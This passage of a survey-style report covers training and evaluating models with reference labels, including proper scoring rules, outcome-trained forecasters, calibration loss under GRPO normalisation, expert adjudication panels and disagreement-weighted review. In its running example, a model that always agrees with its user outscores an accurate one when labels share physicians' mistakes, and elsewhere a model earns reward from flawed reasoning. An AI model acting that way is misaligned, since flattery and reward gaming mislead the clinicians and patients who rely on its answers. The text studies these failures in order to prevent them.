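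The fault is common because most reasoning models are trained with rewards for correctness alone. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that such training makes models worse at judging their own confidence, since it doesn't penalise guessing. Adding a Brier term to the correctness reward improved both their confidence estimates and their answers, and the paper proves that any bounded proper scoring rule would also work.

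In the running example, suppose a model can't identify which of the physicians' opinions are wrong but has learned that 15% are. If it agrees with every opinion at 100% confidence, its average Brier score is 0.15. If it agrees at 85%, the score improves to 0.1275. Thumbs-up ratings don't reward this better-calibrated confidence, and may discourage it if physicians prefer confident answers. By scoring probabilities against outcomes, an operator can reward a model for expressing uncertainty before it can identify the wrong opinions.

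Another common proper rule is the log score, the negative of the cross-entropy penalty used to fit reward models. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% scores −4.6 and a forecast of 50% scores −0.7, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

### Forecasting models trained on resolved events

Public events resolve in large numbers and anyone can check them, so forecasting has become the main testing ground for training on outcomes. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, avoided most of the waiting by backdating the questions:

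1. They chose a past date and used the news up to that date to write a yes-or-no question about something still undecided.
2. The model in training read only that earlier news, reasoned about the question and stated a probability. It did this four times per question.
3. A separate language model, the resolver, read later news and recorded whether the event had happened. It never saw the forecasts.
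4. Each forecast received a log score, and training made the reasoning behind the better-scoring forecasts more likely.

Every event resolved after the model's original training data ended, so the model couldn't have remembered the answer. The team trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 such questions, then tested it on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179, an improvement of 27%. A model seven times larger, without this training, scored 0.211. The trained model's calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. For example, a forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true half the time has a gap of 0.2 on them.

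The starting score of 0.247 was barely better than always predicting 50%, so the model had much room to improve. Still, taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model only brought the score to 0.239, which suggests that the gain came from training on outcomes rather than from steadier guesses.

A hospital could backdate questions in the same way from old patient records, provided it hid everything entered after the decision, which is harder than it sounds. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two ways the answer can leak into a test on past events: the material given to the model may contain later information, or the model's original training data may have included the outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids both by using events that have not yet resolved. It stores each forecast with its date, looks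 up the result when the event is due to resolve and only then fills in the reward, so every label involves a wait.

Patients also differ from news events because forecasts can change what happens to them. If a model warns of a likely relapse and the physician treats the patient early, the relapse may never happen, and a sound warning then counts as a mistake. Xu and colleagues list this feedback between forecasts and outcomes as an unsolved problem.

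An operator also has to choose a scoring rule. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five proper rules by training the same 120-billion-parameter model under each, with 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. Two of the rules come from the beta family, which lets the designer choose where on the probability scale mistakes matter most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50%.

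| Rule used as the reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

A forecaster who said 28.5% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.204, because 28.5% of the test events happened. Training with any of the five rules improved on the untrained model, and the small differences among the best Brier scores mean little. The team repeated the log and Brier runs from three random starting points. On average, the log-trained models had slightly better Brier scores (0.165 against 0.166) and lower calibration error (0.043 against 0.066).

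A statistical breakdown of the errors showed a clearer difference that held up in repeated runs. Models trained on the Brier score drew more information from the evidence, while models trained on the log score gave forecasts with less random variation. An operator who averages several forecasts can cancel much of that variation and might prefer Brier. A physician acting on a single forecast would probably do better with the log rule. A rule like Beta(8,8) seems a poor choice for rare diseases, since it gives little weight to the difference between a 1% risk and a 5% risk.

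### How training can undo a proper rule

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only if the forecaster is trying to maximise the score itself. Training software often changes the score before using it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, samples several answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Standard GRPO then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Subtracting the average preserves the incentive to be honest, but dividing by the standard deviation can remove it.

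*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) demonstrated this for yes-or-no outcomes. They trained a language model to predict whether switching off a given gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from laboratory experiments and a log-score reward. Under standard GRPO, the calibration error was 0.29. Without the division it was 0.04, and two other training methods did about as well. In a simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO pushed every forecast to 1% or 99%, the ends of the permitted scale.

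Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the result to questions with any number of possible answers and derived the probability that training aims for instead of the true one. When the group of sampled answers is large, the target for each outcome k is proportional to:

true probability of k / (spread of the scores when k happens + a small constant)

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's sampled forecasts cluster closely around 70%. Under the Brier score, a small change in the forecast changes the penalty about 2.3 times as much (1.4/0.6) when the event doesn't happen as when it does. The scores are therefore more spread out in the "no" cases, and dividing by the spread gives those cases less influence. By the formula, the target moves from 70% to about 84%. Once the forecasts cluster around 84%, the imbalance is greater and the target moves to about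 93%. The model drifts towards certainty even though the Brier score itself rewards honest forecasts.

In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the division steadily worsened both Brier and log scores during training, whichever of the two served as the reward. The accuracy of the model's top answer hardly changed. An operator who tracked only accuracy would therefore miss the fault, and users would get a model that was far too confident.

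Leaving out the division solves this problem, and *Future-as-Label* had done so. The KL penalty can also interfere, because training then rewards staying close to the old model as well as forecasting well. Turtel and colleagues therefore dropped the penalty when they compared scoring rules.

With the division removed, AlphaBet's model learned both to search for evidence and to forecast from it. On questions with several possible answers, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale from 0 to 2 where spreading probability evenly scores 0.771. Most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities. The team tested this by having models forecast from fixed sets of articles. The articles the trained model had found improved other models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, while the trained model beat its untrained version by about 0.06 when both had the same articles.

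### One outcome is partly luck

The most serious objection to outcome labels is that a good judgement can turn out badly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives the example of a die. The right probability for a six is 1/6, but if a six comes up, that forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.69 and a reckless forecast of 100% gets none. Training on that roll teaches the model to be reckless.

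Over many rolls the honest forecast has a much lower average penalty, 0.14 against 0.83, but training may need very many rolls. Levy measured the problem with school mathematics questions whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model trained on the true answers. For another, Levy replaced each answer at random with 0 or 100, using the true answer as the percentage chance of 100, so an answer of 70 became 100 seven times in ten. After 512 examples, the model trained on true answers was right about 75% of the time and the one trained on random outcomes about 65%. A model rewarded only for correct formatting reached about 67.5%, so training on random outcomes had given no useful improvement.

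However, Levy had used standard GRPO, and wrote in a note added in October 2026 that this weakened the results on outcome-based training. With the division removed, Bereket and Leskovec got well-calibrated probabilities from single noisy outcomes. Their simulation had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, or about 500 outcomes for each probability the model had to learn. Luck averages out slowly. If the true rate is 70%, the rate observed in 100 cases will typically be off by 4 or 5 percentage points, and in 1,000 cases by about 1.5. A hospital department that sees a rare condition ten times a year can't learn much from outcomes alone.

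Developers can get more out of each outcome by scoring several forecasts against it. AlphaBet did this with forecasts made on different dates, turning 1,028 events into 3,965 training cases. Training on several dates per event instead of one lowered the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626, and it helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. But luck in an event's outcome affects every forecast of that event, so four dates for one event provide less information than four separate events.

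Another option is to train on a label that depends less on luck. In a separate experiment, Levy trained small models to match the prices on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price reflects their combined estimate of the probability. A price of 17 cents on the die would teach the right answer directly. The trained models were better at matching market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger general model. But that result measures agreement with bettors, and a model trained this way would also learn the bettors' mistakes. In effect, the operator is training on human judgement again, though it is the pooled judgement of people who lose money when they are wrong.

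The outcome of a yes-or-no question also reveals little about how a model reached its answer. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can earn reward on such questions without reasoning properly, because a bad argument often leads to the right answer when there are only two options. They suggest adding rewards for related sub-questions, which are harder to get right by chance.

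Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) offer direct evidence for this objection in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. They looked for overstated evidence, faulty logic and similar errors in 150 attempts by leading models to forecast 30 open questions on the prediction market Polymarket. Attempts with such errors were correct about as often as attempts without them. Thirty events are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but the finding suggests that an outcome is weak evidence of the quality of any single piece of reasoning.

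They therefore trained a forecaster without using outcomes. An AI judge scored each stage of the model's research on its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping, and gave −1 to any stage with a fatal fault such as an invented fact. The trained 35-billion-parameter model had a Brier score of 0.151 on 229 questions from the public benchmark ForecastBench, compared with 0.198 for the untrained version and 0.184 for OpenAI's GPT‑5.5. A physician's reasoning could in principle get the same kind of review on the day of the decision.

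Outcomes are still needed, although this success weakens the case for training on every one. Chai and colleagues prove that scoring each stage gives a less noisy training signal than the final result does, but the proof assumes that the judge's scores match the average results of good and bad reasoning. Someone has to check that assumption against real events. In one of their tests, a model trained with the same scoring criteria, but with a single score for the whole attempt, fell from 69.8% to 65.1% correct on a set of Polymarket questions. The team found this decline by waiting for the questions to resolve, and the judge's scores could not have revealed it.

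## The case for a panel that settles the answer

Unlike forecasting questions, many questions that experts ask a model never resolve. An oncologist may ask whether a patient qualifies for a certain cell therapy. If the patient never receives it, no later event will show whether the model's answer was right. Other questions, such as how severe the disease in a scan is, depend on judgement. People who favour adjudication panels think several experts should supply the reference label, the answer the operator treats as correct when scoring a model, for such questions.

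The argument for using several experts is that one is often unreliable, especially on the cases that matter. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three Polish specialists graded photographs from 335 screening visits for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. When all three agreed, the eye was nearly always healthy. They agreed on severity for only two of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild. The specialists had no special training in grading, which probably increased their disagreement. Supporters of panels also argue that experts who must explain their answers will correct errors that a simple vote leaves in.

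### Three ways to settle a disagreement

Panels usually follow one of three procedures. Each starts with experts judging the same case without seeing one another's answers.

| Procedure | After the separate judgements | If only one expert noticed a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The operator takes the most common answer | The others outvote that expert |
| Senior arbiter | A more experienced colleague reviews the disputed cases and decides | The finding survives if the arbiter agrees |
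| Discussion until consensus | The experts review the disputed cases together, give reasons and revise their answers until they agree | The finding survives if that expert persuades the others |

A vote works well against errors that experts make independently. In the running example, each physician's opinion is right 85% of the time. Suppose three such physicians answer each yes-or-no question without seeing the model's answer, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that at least two of them are right is:

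0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

Their majority is wrong on about 61 of the 1,000 questions, compared with 150 for a single physician. The accurate model scores about 94% against the majority's answers, and the model that always agrees with its user scores about 81%. The operator would choose the accurate model even though some labels are wrong.

This stops working if the physicians tend to make the same mistakes. If they all learned the same outdated rule and make the same 150 mistakes, the model that agrees with them scores 100% and the accurate one scores 85%. Discussion wouldn't help, because the physicians would already agree.

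Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, tested how repeatable three grading procedures are. They had experienced readers grade photographs of 129 eyes by majority vote, by two readers with a senior arbiter, and by a single reader, and ran each method twice from start to finish. All three were consistent, with a weighted kappa above 0.8 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Majority vote was the most consistent, but it left 11% of the images ungradable, against 1.5% for the other methods, and part of its consistency may come from dropping the hardest images. The team recommended the arbiter because it combined high agreement with little lost data.

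### What discussion added to a vote

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured how much discussion adds to separate grading in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists separately graded photographs for retinopathy on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. They then reviewed every image on which they differed, partly in live sessions, until they agreed. By consensus, they found moderate or worse retinopathy in 210 of 1,813 gradable images.

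| Who graded | Share of the 210 cases found |
|---|---|
| Specialist A | 74.6% |
| Specialist B | 74.4% |
| Specialist C | 82.1% |
| Majority vote of the three | 88.1% |
| Consensus after discussion | 100%, by definition |

The vote missed the other 25 cases (11.9%), which the panel found only through discussion. In 22 of them, the majority had seen no retinopathy. The specialists rarely raised false alarms (each had a specificity of about 99%), so their typical error was to overlook something. A vote handles that kind of error badly because two specialists who overlook a lesion outvote the one who spots it. In total, discussion raised 97 grades and lowered 16.

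Some of the disputes arose because dust or a mark on the camera lens can look like a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is an early sign of the disease. The same mark appears in many photographs, so a panel that recognises it can correct the grades for all of them. The specialists also disagreed about whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage, which can determine whether the disease is graded as mild or moderate.

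Other disputes were about definitions. The written scale was unclear about whether an eye with numerous haemorrhages was moderate or severe, so the panel had to agree on more precise boundaries. When looking for signs of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, some specialists had counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, while the protocol's limit was one. A vote would have hidden that the specialists were applying different rules.

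Three ophthalmologists outside the panel also graded the images, and a retina specialist looked for the reason each time their majority vote differed from the consensus. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of the 193 differences, artefacts for 20%, and confusion between microaneurysms and haemorrhages for 16%.

The consensus grades also helped Krause's team build a model. The team trained it on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades, then tuned it on 3,737 images with consensus grades by choosing settings such as image resolution. Developers who relied on majority votes instead might have missed a real improvement from higher resolution. When the votes served as the reference for detecting mild or worse disease, raising the resolution seemed to bring a gain of less than 1%. Measured against the consensus, it raised the area under the curve (the chance that the model ranks a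 randomly chosen diseased eye above a healthy one) from 0.952 to 0.984.

Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with making the final model substantially better. But that model also had more training data and a newer design than its predecessor, and they don't compare it with an otherwise identical model tuned on majority votes. The study is therefore better evidence that consensus labels help developers compare models than that these labels improve a model by a known amount.

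### Whether the consensus was right

Krause's team measured everyone against the consensus, so the study could not have shown that the consensus was wrong. If a persuasive specialist had talked the other two into seeing a lesion that wasn't there, the team would have counted the original vote as a miss. The panel also discussed only disputed images, so any error all three made stayed in the reference labels. The definition of macular oedema changed too. The labels used for tuning counted deposits within two disc diameters, but those used for the final test counted only deposits within one, so the same eye could count as diseased under the first definition but not the second.

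A better test is to give the same cases to two separate panels and see whether they reach the same answers. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) did this with 1,100 chest X-rays. Six radiologists read each image, three for each panel. Each panel then discussed its disagreements in up to two rounds of anonymous written comments. The table shows how well two single readers agreed and how well the two panels agreed under different procedures. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement. Under the "any reader" rule, a finding counts if even one panel member reports it.

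| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Discussion did clearly better than the vote for fractures and oedema, made little difference for three other findings, and did slightly worse for nodules. Fractures are hard to spot but easy to confirm once pointed out, so the operator could get the same benefit without discussion by accepting every fracture that any reader reports. Oedema is the best case for discussion because readers mostly disagreed about how much fluid was enough to report.

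Sharing reasons can change a majority's mind, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In one case, two of the three radiologists had called a heart normal until the third measured its width against the chest and convinced them. In another, readers disagreed about whether there was a small pneumothorax, and the two panels that discussed it reached opposite conclusions. At least one panel was therefore wrong, and the operator could not have determined which from either discussion.

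Two panels that agree can also miss the same things, and Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to check them against. Agreement on an answer does not guarantee agreement on the reasons. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes three AI agents that chose the same wrong answer about the shape of a skull, although one had interpreted the key sign in the opposite way to the other two.

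### Errors and defensible differences

A panel that must always agree may treat reasonable differences as mistakes. To avoid this, the arbiter can record why the experts differed as well as who was right. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 500 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two oncologists from a group of four answered each question from the patient's records, and they agreed on 65.2% of the questions. A senior haematologist reviewed the disagreements, seeing both answers and their evidence side by side, and could choose either answer or write a third. This produced labels for another 143 questions, which the haematologist sorted into five classes of disagreement.

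| Reason for the disagreement | Share of the 143 questions |
|---|---|
| The answers were equivalent | 39.2% |
| One oncologist made an error that would not change a clinical decision | 36.4% |
| The answers would lead to different care | 8.4% |
| The question or the record was ambiguous | 7.0% |
| Both were right, at different levels of detail | 3.5% |
| Only one oncologist gave an answer (not classified) | 5.6% |

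Fewer than one in ten disagreements would have changed the patient's care. An operator who counted every disagreement as an expert's error would greatly underestimate how reliable the oncologists were.

The same distinction affects how the operator scores a model. When Moll's team tested an AI system on these questions, 115 of its answers differed at least partly from the reference label. The haematologist judged that the reference was wrong in 11 of these cases and that both answers were defensible in another 39. Training on the reference labels without this check would have penalised the model for 50 acceptable answers. The haematologist also wrote the questions and was the only arbiter, which Moll and colleagues list as a limitation. But a second oncologist classified 46 of the 115 cases without seeing the first verdicts, and agreed closely with the haematologist on how serious each case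 was (a kappa of 0.80 on three levels).

Some cases have no clear answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked one radiologist and two trainees to grade 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 4. The readers did not see the labels in the public dataset, the AI's predictions or one another's grades. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.18 on the full scale. They then met to settle their differences and gave 23 of the 50 images grade 1, which the study treats as indeterminate. Images with identical sets of individual grades sometimes received different consensus grades, so the result depended partly on how each conversation went.

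The new labels changed the study's main conclusion. Fifty-one high-school students had classified the images with and without help from an AI model trained on labels from the same public source. The AI's help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when judged by the public labels. On the 27 images the panel could classify, accuracy by the panel's labels rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the original gain came from the 23 doubtful images, where the AI had moved students towards the public label. The benefit also lost statistical significance when the team counted all the doubtful images as healthy, or all as diseased. Baltay and colleagues don't claim that their panel was right and the public labels wrong, but their result shows that a model can appear helpful by teaching people to reproduce the labelling patterns in its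 training data.

Supporters of panels can reply that a panel doesn't have to force an answer. It can mark a case as indeterminate, or the operator can keep the individual votes. In *Ran Score*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had six radiologists label chest X-ray reports and deliberately left out discussion and arbiters. They required four matching votes for a label and excluded uncertain cases, because they wanted the labels to reflect the normal variation between readers. But without discussion, nobody has to explain a dissenting vote, so a lone reader who is right is still outvoted.

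*Judgment Sieve* (2023) helps operators choose between these approaches by separating ambiguity from disagreement. If the question is unclear or the record lacks necessary information, more debate won't help, and the operator should fix the question or find the information. Discussion is useful when experts understand the question in the same way and still differ. In training, an operator should therefore not penalise a model for giving either of two defensible answers, even if the panel eventually settled firmly on one.

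### Deference to senior members

Some panels give senior members more say by design. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction*, Zhong, Porto and colleagues (2026) had six people review 160 items from stroke reports where an AI model and hospital staff had recorded different answers. Each senior physician's vote counted 0.7, the fourth-year medical student's 0.4, the second-year student's 0.2 and the two first-year students' 0.1 each.

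Two physicians who agree have 1.4 of the 2.2 points, so the students cannot outvote them. If the physicians split on a yes-or-no question, the students decide, but the vote ties at 1.1 points each if the fourth-year student sides with one physician and the other three students side with the second.

The two physicians and the fourth-year student scored at least 95% on every type of item, while one first-year student scored as low as 50% on the hardest type. Experience probably makes a difference, but Zhong and colleagues scored everyone against the same weighted vote, so a student who noticed something that both physicians had missed would have been marked wrong. The scores therefore can't show whether the weights were right. An operator could test the weights on cases with a known outcome, and could base them on accuracy there instead of on seniority.

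In a live discussion, deference is harder to see because no one records how much weight each person gives to the others' opinions. Duggan's team hid the readers' names and had them exchange written comments to limit the influence of any dominant voice. The panels still resolved 88% of their disagreements within two rounds. The experiment shows that anonymous discussion is practical, but not how much deference it prevents, because the team did not run a version with names.

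Remote panels can also match panels that meet in person. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared face-to-face discussion among retina specialists with two remote versions, in which specialists reviewed images at different times through a shared tool. In one version they graded only the overall severity, and in the other they also filled in a rubric for individual features of the disease. The four remote panels agreed closely with the face-to-face panel, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.96, and the panels with the rubric needed fewer rounds. A rubric probably helps by showing the specialists which feature they disagree about. But because the face-to-face panel was the standard, the comparison can't show whether its members had deferred to one another.

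### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Experts who see an answer before forming their own may stay too close to it, an effect called anchoring. When a panel reviews a model's work, anchoring can lead the experts to accept the model's mistake as the reference label, and training then reinforces the mistake.

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) recorded medical experts' verdicts on sections of chatbot answers to health questions, before and after the experts read comments from earlier raters and an AI judge. The comments were meant to help, and after reading them, some experts who had at first found no error reported one. Some of those errors were major. But Cecil and Freedman warn that a convincing comment can also be wrong, and without an independent answer they could not say how often that happened. One expert's revised verdict was also not enough to settle the answer, since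 two medical experts who reviewed the same section disagreed 19% of the time.

An AI model can influence the labels even if no expert sees its answer. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with regional graders in Thailand's national screening programme. When the algorithm and the grader gave the same severity grade to an image that specialists had not adjudicated, that grade became the reference label. If both had made the same mistake, the study counted both as correct.

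The usual remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the experts have recorded their own. Moll's oncologists and Baltay's radiology readers worked this way. This is harder when the panel has to judge a long draft, since members must read the draft to assess it. They could still use the patient's record to write down the main facts or the diagnosis they expect before opening the draft. If the operator keeps the judgements from before and after, as Cecil and Freedman did, it can at least see where the AI's answer changed a judgement and recheck some of those cases.

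### Cost

Panels take a lot of expert time because they need several judgements for each label. The myeloma study used 1,000 separate answers from oncologists and 145 reviews by the haematologist to produce 469 labels, or about 2.4 expert judgements per label. Duggan's method could require nine readings of a single image from a panel of three, across the first reading and two rounds of discussion. No hospital could do this for every answer a heavily used model produces.

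Supporters can answer that a panel doesn't have to settle every case. In the retinopathy study, the number of adjudicated images was only 0.22% of the number used for training. An operator can use the panel's answers to choose between models, and train mostly on cheaper labels. Experts also need to discuss only the cases they disagree on, which were about a third of the total in the myeloma study.

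Some projects spend even less on expert review. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians reviewed 50 cases, drawn from a list that ranked cases by how far the original label differed from a recomputed one. One physician reviewed each case, once. That makes expert review affordable, but without a panel, no colleague is there to notice the physician's mistakes.

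## The case for reviewing the answers experts disagree on

A hospital that can't afford to have a panel review every answer has to choose which ones to send. Supporters of disagreement-weighted sampling would first collect cheap ratings from two or three experts, then concentrate panel reviews on the answers where those ratings differ. If two experts give opposite answers to a plain question of fact, at least one is wrong, and a review can show which. If they agree, a review will usually confirm what the operator already believed.

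The myeloma study described earlier used a simple version of this approach, in which the senior haematologist reviewed only the questions two oncologists had disagreed on. Disagreement-weighted sampling also gives the other answers a small chance of review, so the operator can learn how often experts agree but are wrong.

### From ratings to a review probability

Suppose a share p of an answer's raters call it correct. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) measures disagreement by the variance, p(1 − p), which is 0 when all raters agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. Another measure is the entropy, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of raters who choose option k. For yes-or-no ratings, entropy runs from 0 to 1 and ranks answers in the same order as the variance.

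The two measures can differ on longer scales. If four experts grade the severity of a disease as 2, 2, 3 and 3, the entropy is 1 and the variance is 0.25. If they grade it 1, 1, 5 and 5, the entropy is still 1, but the variance is 4. Variance suits scales on which a large gap is worse than a small one, while entropy suits unordered options such as competing diagnoses.

The operator then turns each score into a chance of review:

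review probability = number of reviews × the answer's score / total of all the scores

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses this rule with a predictive model's uncertainty as the score. With 200 reviews and scores that add up to 400, an answer with a score of 1 has a 50% chance of review, and one with a score of 0.2 has a 10% chance. An answer with a score of zero would have no chance, so the operator has to set a minimum.

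### Finding errors and counting them

In an invented example, experts give first-pass ratings to 1,000 answers. They disagree on 200, of which 80 (40%) are wrong. They agree that the other 800 are right, but 40 of those (5%) are wrong, which brings the total to 120 wrong answers. The operator can carry out only 200 full reviews, which are always correct.

| How the operator spends 200 reviews | Errors found, on average | Error rate among reviewed answers | Weighted estimate of all errors |
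|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 24 | 12% | 120, typically off by about 21 |
| All on split answers | 80 | 40% | Impossible, since no agreed answer has a chance of review |
| 150 on split answers, 50 on agreed ones | 62.5 | 31% | 120, typically off by about 24 |

Reviewing only the split answers finds the most errors, but it misses all 40 errors in the answers the experts agreed on. An operator who assumed the reviewed answers were typical would also estimate the error rate at 40%, more than three times the true rate of 12%.

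The mixed plan finds about 62 errors, and this count can be corrected to estimate the total. Each reviewed answer is weighted by one divided by its probability of review. A split answer has a 150/200 = 75% chance of review, so each error found there counts as 1.33. An agreed answer has a 50/800 = 6.25% chance, so each error found there counts as 16. The estimated total is 60 × 1.33 + 2.5 × 16 = 80 + 40 = 120 errors. The correction works because an agreed answer is reviewed one time in 16 and counts 16 times when it is, so it contributes the right amount on average over many repetitions.

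Any single estimate can still be some way off. There is about a 7% chance that the 50 agreed answers include none of the 40 errors, and the estimate would then be only about 80. In this example the mixed plan finds more than twice as many errors as random review but measures the total slightly less precisely. According to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025), the estimate is most precise when the probability of reviewing an answer is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error in the operator's starting guess. If the operator starts by assuming every answer is right, a split answer should be √(0.40/0.05) ≈ 2.8 times as likely to be reviewed as an agreed one. The mixed plan makes it 12 times as likely, which suits an operator who mainly wants to find and correct errors.

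The same weights matter in training. Without them, a reward model would learn from a set of reviewed answers in which 31% are wrong, and it would underrate the kind of answers experts agree on.

Poor scores can make this method worse than random sampling. Li and colleagues show this with a survey on a president's approval rating, using a model trained on too little data to judge its own uncertainty. The trouble comes from answers that seem safe and turn out to be wrong. If one has a 1% chance of review and the operator happens to review it, it counts as 100 errors. Their remedy is to mix the two kinds of sampling:

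review probability = (1 − ρ) × score-based probability + ρ × equal probability

They estimate the best ρ from data and prove that, with enough data and a good estimate of ρ, the result is at least as precise as either method alone. Ma and Candès (2026) address the same weakness in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* by learning a smooth rule that converts uncertainty scores into review probabilities. Their tests include images of breast cancer tissue.

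### Predicting disagreement before anyone rates the case

Most answers in a deployed product have one rating or none, so the operator often can't measure disagreement. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained models to predict disagreement between doctors from photographs of the retina. In more than 20% of their images, doctors' grades fell on both sides of the threshold for referring a patient to a specialist.

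One way to predict how much doctors will disagree is to train a classifier to predict the distribution of their grades, then calculate its spread. Another, direct uncertainty prediction, trains a model on the disagreement scores themselves. The direct method has an advantage when doctors have information that the model lacks.

Suppose two equally common kinds of patient have photographs that look the same, but only one kind has blurred vision. Doctors who know the symptoms would refer 90% of the patients with blurred vision and 10% of those without it. In either case, two doctors who see the same patient would disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A classifier that sees only the photograph would predict a 50% chance of referral, which implies that two doctors would disagree 50% of the time. This estimate is too high because the classifier lacks the symptom information that the doctors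 have. A model trained on the doctors' disagreement scores would learn the correct 18%. Raghu and colleagues prove that the classifier method overestimates disagreement in this way for a broad family of scores, including variance and entropy.

The difference was modest. The direct method ranked a high-disagreement image above a low-disagreement one 78.1% of the time, against 76.6% for the best classifier. The team also used a small set of images graded by a panel to test which scores best identified images where the individual doctors' majority grade differed from the panel's. The direct method scored up to 81.0% and the classifiers up to 79.0%. The direct method's ranking of the images by difficulty was about as accurate as one based on five doctors' grades, while the classifiers' ranking was about as accurate as one based on four.

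Both methods did even better on images where the majority had seen no retinopathy (84.6% and 81.3%). Predicting disagreement can therefore help find some errors that most doctors share, which an operator with only two or three ratings might record as agreement.

Predicting disagreement about text has been harder. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) tested both methods on offensive, hateful and toxic comments and found that they worked about equally well. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was only about 0.3 to 0.45, and the models tended to underestimate disagreement when raters held opposite views. The models were given the same short texts as the raters, so there was probably little hidden information for the direct method to use.

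Disagreement about medical answers is harder to predict. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied 60,896 physician judgements of whether chatbot answers met set criteria. Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. A model given simple features such as the answer's length rated a split case as more likely to divide physicians than an agreed one 58% of the time, and models given a numerical summary of the full text did no better than chance. Disagreement about a written answer may depend on how one sentence relates to one criterion, whereas a retinal photograph either shows a possible lesion or doesn't.

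Incomplete or ambiguous questions stood out as a cause of disagreement. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. When the medical evidence was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, hardly more than usual. An operator could flag questions with missing details, but these flags would predict only a small part of the disagreement.

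Asking one language model the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking several experts. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports that models nearly always repeated their own recommendation, even on cases that divided physicians. The average correlation between how much a model's answers varied and how much physicians disagreed was −0.005. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) compares labels from different companies' models and directs experts to the categories on which the models differ. In its preliminary tests, agreement depended more on the underlying model than on the kind of expert it was told to imitate, so telling one model to imitate several kinds of expert adds little variety.

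### Split votes in preference training

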